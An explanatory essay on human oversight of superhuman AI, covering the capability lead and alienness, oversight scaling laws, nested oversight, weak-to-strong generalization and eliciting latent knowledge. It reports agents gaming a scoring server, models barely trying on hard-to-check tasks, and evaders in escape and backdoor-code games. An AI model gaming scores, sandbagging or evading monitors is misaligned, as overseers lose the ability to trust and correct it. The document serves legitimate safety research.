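# Capability gaps and alien minds as obstacles to human oversight of superhuman AI

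## What are the two obstacles, and how do they differ?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. AI safety researchers expect two obstacles to make this harder as systems improve. A system may be so much more capable than its overseers that they can no longer tell its good work from its bad work. It may also work in ways so unlike human thinking that people misread it, even where it is no more capable than they are. Both obstacles apply to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Either can occur without the other, and they call for different remedies.

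### What an evaluator does

An evaluator, or overseer, is the person who judges whether an AI system's work or behaviour is acceptable, alone or with the help of tools. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a Dagstuhl seminar on human oversight, defines the task as monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. The evaluator judges both the output, for example whether a program runs or a diagnosis is right, and the process behind it, such as the reasoning a model writes down or the commands it runs. The evaluator must also be able to correct or stop the system, which is of little use unless they can tell when to do so.

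Developers depend on evaluators well before a system reaches its users. They usually turn a raw language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare the model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The actual quality of an answer affects this process only through people's judgments of it.

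Suppose that 20 answers in every 100 contain an error and that raters notice half of these errors. Training removes the errors that raters notice but not the others, and it may make the others more common if they make an answer look better. The raters then see no errors, although at least 10 answers in 100 are still wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that when AI systems that write research are trained for human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

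This weakness grows as AI becomes more capable. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) graphed the difficulty of the tasks AI can take on, which rises as AI progresses, against the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, which does not. He expected RLHF to start failing where the two lines cross.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker evaluator judge a stronger system, usually with help from other AI systems. In Leike's example, one language model writes an entire code base and another points out possible bugs, which a person then confirms or dismisses. The term's focus has shifted somewhat from the scarcity of human attention to the limits of human ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues about making good use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 definition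 by Bowman and colleagues about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Current usage is closer to the 2022 definition. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for example, describes the aim as enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. These methods remain largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

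### Capability lead

A capability lead is how much better a system is than its evaluator at the tasks that matter for oversight. A program that beats its evaluator at chess has no relevant lead if the evaluator's job is to check the program's invoices. A relevant lead can be in speed, breadth of knowledge or depth of reasoning.

AI can produce work faster than anyone can read it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, act faster and in greater volume than the person legally responsible for them can supervise, and that the problem becomes acute when one person is responsible for many agents. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. At that ratio, a researcher there who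 did nothing but review would have about three workdays of agent work to check each day.

Even with plenty of time, an evaluator may lack the breadth of expertise needed to check an answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses the case in which no single expert can verify a whole answer, and proposes asking specialists only for the partial judgements they can give. For instance, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

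Depth is the lead an AI still has when its evaluator has unlimited time and access to every specialist but cannot follow its reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues think that methods for making a superintelligence safe may rest on arguments of this kind, in which human reviewers could not spot a mistake if there were one. Hiring more reviewers does not solve this, because they could not follow the argument either.

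### Alienness

Alienness is how far a system's concepts, errors or motives differ from human ones, whatever its level of ability.

Alien concepts are ways of dividing up the world that have no ready human counterpart. Bowkis and colleagues expect that as AI agents take over writing safety assessments, the assessments will drift towards concepts and structures unfamiliar to people. Agents might also rely on rules of thumb learned from patterns across vast amounts of data. An evaluator could then read an entire assessment without understanding its claims.

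Alien errors are mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test can tell its purpose from the file name. Renaming the file takes seconds, but a reviewer has to think to check the name, and subtler clues that no human reviewer would check could also reveal the test's purpose.

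Alien motives undermine a kind of trust that people place in each other without noticing. A commenter on the essay *Benchmarking real work*, who has experience keeping software services running, observed that human engineers write sound code partly because they do not want a call at two in the morning when it breaks. Reviewers can rely on that motive as well as on what they see in the code. An AI system does not live with the consequences of its work in the same way, so reviewers of its code lose that reason for confidence. People disagree about how much alien motives matter. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that they are dangerous in a system that forcefully pursues long-term goals of its own, but adds that human-like motives with small flaws would be dangerous there too. He thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely,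 and that this aim tolerates far more error.

When a system is both far more capable than its human evaluators and alien to them, it can be unclear which obstacle is making oversight difficult. One way to separate the two is to imagine a human expert who matches the system in speed, knowledge and reasoning. If this expert could follow and check something that the real evaluator finds difficult, the difficulty comes from the capability gap. Anything that would still puzzle the expert is due to alienness. The table gives an example of each combination.

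| | Familiar thinking | Alien thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no lead | A junior colleague. The evaluator could do the work and knows the usual mistakes. | An image classifier with odd errors. It sorts photographs no better than its user does, but fails on some that no person would get wrong. |
| Large lead | A human expert running a hundred times faster. Each piece of work makes sense, but there is far too much of it. | A superintelligence unlike us. The evaluator can neither follow the work nor guess where it is likely to fail. |

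The fast expert does in one day what would take an ordinary expert a hundred working days. If checking takes a twentieth of that time, she needs five full-time reviewers. That is expensive but possible, and the reviewers know where to look because they know where experts of her kind cut corners. Anyone can check one of the image classifier's photographs at a glance, but the user does not know which ones to check, and a sample of those that people find difficult would miss the failures. The expert's case is manageable because people can predict the errors, and the classifier's because each check is easy, but an evaluator of the superintelligence has neither advantage.

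### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much a lead harms oversight also depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree. *Benchmarking real work* uses "fuzzy" slightly differently. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether the work meets it.

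The difference in usage matters because some tasks without clear criteria are easy to judge. Almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for deciding. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People have trouble with these even when no machine is involved. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, without evidence for it.

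An evaluator can judge a crisp task with little loss of accuracy even when the system is far more capable. In chess, Leike's example, nobody has to understand a program's strategy to see who won. On a fuzzy task, the evaluator's judgement is the only measure of success, so any lead the system has makes that measure less reliable. Judging the process is less help on fuzzy tasks, where it is most needed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that scoring a model's intermediate steps works best in mathematics, where each step can have a checkable answer, and that the open-ended work of agents often has no comparable steps. Many tasks that look crisp also have fuzzy parts. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to present what it finds, and those choices affect the conclusion.

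### Where AI systems lead human experts

In late 2026, AI's clearest leads over humans are on crisp tasks. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch called the tier saturated. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten open problems on which mathematicians had made little or no progress for at least a decade. Its staff had the proofs verified in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, according to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't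 crack*. Oversight works here despite the very large lead because the task is crisp.

Announcements of this kind leave out the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Human experts had not solved any of the 68, so Astra's low score does not put it behind them.

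Outside mathematics, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with 12 junior accountants on four simplified, well-defined tasks. The accountants averaged about 37% and mostly took 30 to 180 minutes. Claude got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. The study is small and comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models. In scientific programming, Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, if the brief account in EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) is right.

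AI models still struggle with longer and less tidy work. GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, places models in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours. In its finance case, a model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12% overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. It also reports SemiAnalysis's criticism of GDPval, an older OpenAI test of professional tasks. Human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of GDPval, so some professional work is hard even for experts to grade. OpenAI's internal figures for October, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, show agents finishing 46% of such tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The agents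 still do poorly at research judgement, and work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt complained in April that AI systems seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check.

The evidence is most divided on reviewing, which is the evaluator's own job. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by a Claude model with reviews by well-paid academics. Another AI model preferred Claude's review in every pair. Three former journal editors preferred it 87% of the time, though on only ten pairs, as Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* noted. Studies with planted errors are more informative, because a reader can prefer a review that misses a fatal flaw,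 but their results conflict. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, put one flaw into each of 200 published articles, and four AI models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of them. *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, on the Polish site GeekWeek, describes a medical preprint in which the best of 15 models found 96% of planted errors, against 27% for human reviewers of the same papers in 2008. The human reviewers had not been asked to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection. AI reviewers have probably overtaken hurried human ones at finding methodological errors in clinical trials. Whether they have elsewhere seems to depend heavily on the model and the kind of flaw.

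For most work, people can still understand what they are judging. After the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Leike, by then at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand their models' outputs. He also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite months of work on scalable oversight. If systems keep improving, people will lose this advantage in one field after another. It will then become urgent to know whether a system's lead or its alienness is harder to overcome, and whether and when its lead could grow so large that nothing people contribute to controlling it makes a difference.

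## How quickly does oversight fail as the capability lead grows?

How quickly oversight fails depends on the size of the lead and on whether extra ability helps the overseer or the overseen system more. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify this using games in which one language model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. In three of the four games, it estimates that overseers facing a system rated 400 points above them would succeed only about one time in ten, even with help from models of intermediate capability.

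### Oversight as a rated game

The estimates use Elo ratings, which chess players know as a score of playing strength. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the system trying to evade it has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. Under the formula, every 400 points the overseer falls behind divides its odds of winning by ten. Its chance of winning is 24% at 200 points behind, 9% at 400, 1% at 800 and 0.3% at 1,000. The chance shrinks fast, but there is no threshold at which oversight suddenly stops working.

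Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one for overseeing and one for evading, since a model that is good at spotting lies may be poor at telling them. They had each overseer play each evader many times and chose the ratings that best predicted the results. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A lead in general ability matters for oversight only to the extent that it improves how a model plays the game.

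They expect it to carry over along a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability $g_1$, a model cannot play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference, just as a toddler who gets slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess. Above a higher level $g_2$, the model already plays as well as anyone can, like an adult at noughts and crosses. Between the two, the rating in the game rises in a straight line:

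$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha (g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. With a slope of 2, a lead of 100 points in general ability becomes a lead of 200 points in the game.

Engels and colleagues checked the shape on a simple counting game in which two players take turns to count upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever reaches 21 wins. They asked language models to write programs that play the game and set the programs against each other. The ratings showed a lower plateau, a rise, and then an upper plateau once models had found the winning strategy, although some weaker models deviated from the curve.

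The upper plateau could matter a lot for overseeing superintelligence. If skill at evading oversight plateaus at some level of capability, a system far above that level is no harder to oversee than one that has just reached it. If skill at overseeing plateaus and skill at evading does not, making overseers more capable eventually stops helping. The estimates for the four oversight games assume that neither side reaches a plateau.

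### Results from four games

The games used 14 language models, with Arena ratings from 1103 (the small Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (an early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o).

In Debate, the overseer is a judge. Two models take opposite sides of a question and argue for three rounds, and each can read everything said so far. The judge then reads the transcript and wins if it picks the correct answer. When the question is about an article, only the debaters can read the article, which imitates an overseer who knows less than the system. The idea is that a weak judge who could not check a persuasive argument alone may notice its flaws when an opponent points them out.

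Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four existing tests. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. The researchers had expected this result for debaters, because debaters argue against each other. The pattern was similar on a test of reading long texts and on one of formal logic. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, greater capability made little difference for judges or debaters.

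The result is encouraging because a developer could improve oversight by using a better judge without worrying as much about better debaters. But the result depends on the debaters opposing each other. Two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true. Engels and colleagues set both problems aside.

The slopes differ in the other three games. In Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent, both sides improve with general ability, but the villagers, who act as overseers, improve faster. In Wargames, a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from a fictional company, the overseer improves while the evader's rating stays mostly flat. In Backdoor Code, where an overseer inspects programs for a hidden flaw, the evader improves steeply while the overseer barely improves. Overseers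 start ahead, but their advantage shrinks as both sides become more capable.

### Why intermediate overseers help only up to a point

An overseer who is unlikely to beat a much stronger system directly might do better in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger system becomes trusted and oversees the next. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that every step in the chain succeeds.

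The calculation is simplest when both slopes are 1. Let $G$ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and $D$ the number of points by which the final system's evading rating exceeds the first overseer's rating. If $n$ steps divide the general gap equally, the chain succeeds with probability

$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - G + G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Suppose that $G$ is 500 and $D$ is 300. With one step, the overseer is 300 points behind in the game and wins 15.1% of the time. With two steps, the overseer oversees an intermediate model 250 points above it in general ability, and that model oversees the final system. The intermediate model's evading rating is 250 points below the final system's, so the first overseer is only 50 points behind it and wins 42.9% of the time. The intermediate model is also 250 points better at overseeing than the first overseer, so it is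 50 points behind the final system and wins 42.9% of the time too. Both steps succeed with probability 0.429 × 0.429, or 18.4%. The table continues the calculation.

| Number of steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 54.8% | 16.4% |
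| 10 | 150 points ahead | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Adding steps helps at first because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level, but it eventually hurts because each step is another chance to fail. In this example, an overseer has a 200-point advantage over a system of equal general ability. Smaller steps can bring its lead closer to 200 points but never above that, and even with a 200-point lead it would lose 24% of the time. Once the steps are small, adding another barely improves the odds at the other steps and multiplies the overall chance of success by about three quarters.

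Nested oversight therefore needs a game that favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. If equals are evenly matched and the general gap is 400 points, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps only 5.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in such an even game with slopes of 1. Nesting can help a lot if the game strongly favours overseers. If $D$ stays at 300 but $G$ rises to 1,500, an overseer is 1,200 points ahead of an evader of equal general ability. One step still succeeds 15.1% of the time, but five steps succeed 97% of the time. The larger general gap helps here only because the deficit in the game stays the same, which makes evading much harder at every level of ability.

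The results from the four oversight games are nowhere near this. With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that nested oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's figure is barely above chance, because a judge who guesses gets half the answers right, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. As the gap grows, the success rate in Debate levels off near 50%.

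Wargames has the lowest success rate even though greater ability helps its overseers more than its evaders. The best number of steps gives only 9.4%, so a single step can do no better. By the Elo formula, the overseer therefore starts at least 390 points behind in the game. A gap of 400 points is too small for the favourable slope to make up that deficit. In Backdoor Code, the overseer starts well but the slope is unfavourable. The best plan there is to use two steps over a middle range of gaps and only one when the gap is large. The researchers conclude that a good oversight method should give the overseer both an initial advantage and the steeper slope.

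According to a post by members of the team, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls quickly towards zero beyond a general gap of about 1,000 points. Debate must be an exception, because its success rate has a floor of 50%. A thousand points is less than four times the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the experiment.

Such failure rates are far above those accepted for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite US standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than one damaged core per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. They also point out that developers may have to oversee a new system repeatedly. If a single failure causes a permanent loss of control and each attempt fails with probability $p$, the chance of still being in control after $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$. That chance falls below half by the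 seventh attempt if the failure rate is 10%, and by the 69th if it is 1%.

The arithmetic treats the steps as independent. In practice, a failure at one step could make the next more likely to fail, for example if a system that evaded oversight becomes the next trusted overseer. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether developers could build such a chain from real generations of models.

### Training a strong model with weak judgements

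Catching a system that tries to evade oversight is only part of an overseer's job. A large capability lead also makes the human judgements that developers rely on in training less reliable. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hoped that a strong model would learn what its evaluator meant rather than copy the evaluator's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they ran an experiment in which a small language model took the place of the human evaluator.

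Researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on these labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model does better than the small one whose labels it learned from.

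The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 70% of answers right, and the large model gets 90% right after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 80% right after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 10 of the 20 points between them, for a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

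A student model can outdo the teacher it is trained to imitate. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because a large model already has much of the relevant knowledge from its initial training on text, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to do. For instance, a model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether code does what its user asked for, even if nobody has shown it perfect examples of that judgement.

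The larger models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the effect of the gap varied by task. The pairs covered a range of seven orders of magnitude in the computation used for initial training:

- On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Larger students recovered more, and even the widest gaps left a PGR above 0.2.
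- On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of a small gap, but almost nothing when the weakest models supervised them. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share.
- When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. They rarely recovered more than 20%, even when the gap was small.

The poor result on ChatGPT answers is worrying because the reward model in RLHF is trained to predict human preferences. Burns and colleagues took it as evidence that RLHF would work badly on superhuman models without new techniques.

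Simple changes to the training helped on some tasks. One rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. For the widest gap on language questions, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Burns and colleagues also tried a version of nesting, in which each model labels examples for a slightly larger one. It helped on chess, where students recovered much of a small gap but little of a large one. It made little difference on language questions and none on ChatGPT answers, where larger gaps had not reduced the share recovered. This fits the Elo calculation, in which splitting a gap into steps is worthwhile only if the smaller steps are much easier.

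The main danger is that the student learns to copy its supervisor's errors. When the gap was large, students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the training examples once. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao et al., 2025) helps explain why. It shows mathematically that the student's expected gain depends on how far its predictions depart from its supervisor's, so a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would gain nothing.

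More supervision can therefore make the result worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable. A company that responded to a growing capability lead by collecting more human ratings could have the same problem.

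Other recent experiments differ on how much the gap matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters improved more when it learned from another of that size than from one with 1.5 billion. But using a larger student also helped, so a bigger gap is not always worse if it comes from a better student. The setting can matter more than the size of either model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), image classifiers learned from a weak supervisor labelling kinds of images it had not trained on. With 11 of 19 types of image corruption, the student ended up worse than the supervisor. People supervising superhuman systems would also often have to judge unfamiliar work.

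In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI systems look for better ways for a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two human researchers first spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test about preferences between chat answers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

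This does not mean the problem is nearly solved. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and that another successful method made coding performance worse. When the team tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The team had tested only one idea in this trial and thought a better set-up might work.

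The Claude agents also had help that an overseer of a superhuman system would lack. They could submit answers as often as they liked to a server that held the correct ones and sent back a PGR score. Some agents exploited this to work out individual answers, and others found shortcuts that ignored the weak supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Even without cheating, the agents could learn from repeated scores which methods worked. Nobody could provide those scores for a task if no person knew the right answer.

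### What the experiments do not vary

The ratings in the oversight games only roughly measure the capability lead that matters for oversight. A model can gain votes on Chatbot Arena through a pleasant style as well as better reasoning, and Engels and colleagues suspect this explains some of the odd results in their counting game. The strongest and weakest models were also only 274 points apart, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any pair that played, and those for 1,000 points extend them much further.

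Moreover, researchers told the evaders to deceive or escape but did not train them to do it well. A system that had practised evasion could have a steeper slope. Real overseers may also have advantages that the games leave out, such as weeks to investigate or the option of not using a system they do not understand.

Another limitation is that both sides are language models trained on human text. A weak model may miss a flaw in a stronger model's argument, but the two have learned largely the same concepts from similar material. The experiments therefore vary the capability lead a great deal while hardly varying how alien the stronger model is. Since the measured failures come mostly from the lead, we can learn little from them about overseeing a stronger system that also thinks in unfamiliar ways.

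Burns and colleagues recognise a related problem in their own work. The strong models had seen many examples of people doing the tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out familiar knowledge. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out because no human examples of it exist. Future models may also understand how people judge things much better than GPT-4 understood how a small model does, which would make it easier for them to learn to give the answer a human evaluator would give, mistakes included. Both differences suggest that an equally large lead over human evaluators would produce worse results than those from 2023.

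### Why a lead over all human judges is hard to measure

These experiments are possible because someone knows the right answers. The researchers can tell whether the judge in Debate chose correctly, and they can calculate a PGR by training the strong model on correct labels. If a system surpasses every available expert, people may not know how large its lead is, or even that it has one.

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* illustrates this with chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and their grades would have ranked programs quite well for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves they preferred were not always the ones that won. Grandmasters playing against a program could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly better than they were or far better. We know how strong the programs are because they play each other, and the rules decide who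 wins.

Games against people are not enough to measure how far a program has surpassed them. Under the Elo formula, a person should win about one game in 1,000 against a program rated 1,200 points higher, and about one in 30 million against a program rated 3,000 points higher. The person would probably lose all of a hundred games against either program, so the results could not distinguish the two. Games between programs of intermediate strength can help measure the gap, but only where there is a reliable way to decide who won each game.

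Most work has no such referee. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 medical scans show an early cancer, and the best panel of doctors can find 90 of them. If the panel's opinion serves as the answer key, a program that finds all 100 is marked wrong on ten scans and scores 99%, while a program that copies the panel scores 100%, so the test ranks the better program lower. Manheim notes that later diagnoses could reveal the mistake, if anyone went back to check. But when a program recommends an unusual treatment, doctors may reject it, so nobody learns whether it would have worked.

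Even a good objective measure may cover only part of an ability. Manheim observes that accident rates can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. But if the cars must obey the speed limit, we cannot tell from those rates whether they could drive safely at much higher speeds.

Harder tests are a partial solution. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write and check easy questions, but hard ones need writers at or near the limit of human ability in the subject. These writers also have to establish the right answer where experts may disagree. As AI systems improve, fewer people can write useful questions.

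Researchers are also trying to get more information out of tests that systems have already mastered. Two models that answer every question correctly may still reach their answers in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes attempts to predict models' performance on harder tasks from transcripts of their correct answers to easier ones. The transcripts did contain useful information, since hiding the models' written reasoning made prediction errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. But the methods did not remain reliable under every change in the models or tasks, and researchers still needed harder tasks with known answers to check the predictions.

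*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open research problem the design of tests that remain informative beyond human level and need little or no human input. One approach it discusses is to define a problem's difficulty mathematically, by the complexity of the pattern a system has to find, instead of by how people perform. Such tests could track general problem-solving ability far beyond our own. They would be less useful for measuring a lead on fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a safety argument is sound, because a mathematical measure of difficulty does not supply the correct judgement.

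## Why can a system be hard to oversee without being more capable?

An evaluator who is more intelligent than an AI system can still misjudge its work. The system may know something that the evaluator does not, or it may represent what it knows in unfamiliar concepts. Researchers described both problems before they had ways to measure them in advanced systems. Measurements since then have given mixed results. Image classifiers and game-playing programs make some very strange mistakes, but language models have learned many human concepts from human text.

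### Informed oversight

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem. His example was an overseer who wants an AI agent to create original art but cannot tell an original picture from a plagiarised one. The overseer may be the better artist and critic, but the agent has information about where the picture came from that the overseer lacks. To check for plagiarism, the overseer would have to compare the picture with everything the agent might have copied.

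Suppose an original picture is worth 1 to the overseer and a copy is worth nothing. The overseer knows that one in ten of the agent's pictures is a copy, but not which ones, so it gives every picture a reward of 0.9. Originals and copies get the same reward, so training does not encourage the agent to be original. If copies look more polished and get 0.95, training encourages the agent to copy. The overseer may notice that copies are becoming more common and lower all the rewards, but copies will still get a higher reward than originals.

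Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a condition for avoiding this. Let $U(y)$ be the true value of an action $y$ and $B(y)$ the reward the overseer gives for it. The reward must be an efficient estimate of the value relative to the agent, which means that the agent cannot predict whether the reward for an action will be too high or too low. One way to write this is

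$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)] \quad \text{for every action } y \text{ open to the agent}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average expected by someone who knows everything the agent knows. If the condition holds, the action with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value. A reward of 0.9 for every picture fails the test. It is correct on average given what the overseer knows, but the agent knows that a particular picture is a copy, for which the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.

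The condition may fail even when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent, because the agent may have thoughts while choosing its action that the overseer never has. Arbital illustrates this with SHA256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of fixed length and that nobody knows how to reverse. Suppose the overseer wants strings produced from inputs that begin with 111. The agent can choose such an input and scramble it instantly. The overseer sees only the result, and being much cleverer than the agent does not help it recover the input.

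The agent can easily fix this case by giving the overseer the input along with the string, so that the overseer can check it by running the function. But if the overseer wants strings that do not come from inputs beginning with 111, the agent has no short proof that its string is acceptable, although an input beginning with 111 that produces the string would prove it unacceptable. A comment on the Arbital entry draws this distinction. Plagiarism resembles the harder case, because producing the source would prove that a picture is a copy, but there is no short proof that a picture has no source. An agent that has copied a picture has the evidence of copying but gains nothing by revealing it. Debate tries to solve this by rewarding a second system for finding such evidence.

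An overseer that refused to reward anything it did not understand would rule out much useful work. Some actions have good results for reasons that are hard to discover, and for almost every action, the overseer understands only some of the consequences. For example, if an agent defends a computer network, the overseer can watch every bit it sends without knowing what the bits do. The agent can hardly defend anything if the overseer blocks all unexplained traffic, but if the overseer allows it, a harmful command can pass as a routine one.

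A more promising solution is to show the overseer both the agent's reasoning and its output. An overseer who has all the agent's information can in principle judge the action as well as the agent can. But Arbital points out that this requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent thinks.

### Ontology mismatch

An ontology here is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when a system's concepts do not map onto its evaluator's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond.

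An AI system operates the vault's locks and devices. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People use these forecasts to choose actions that appear to keep the diamond safe. But some actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a false image. To forecast the camera image correctly in these cases, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but the people see only a diamond on its stand.

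Developers could therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They would train it on simple situations in which people are sure what happened, and hope it also answered correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator puts what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with whatever it calculates a person who saw the video would believe. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

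| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its stand | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and makes the camera show a false image | No | Yes |

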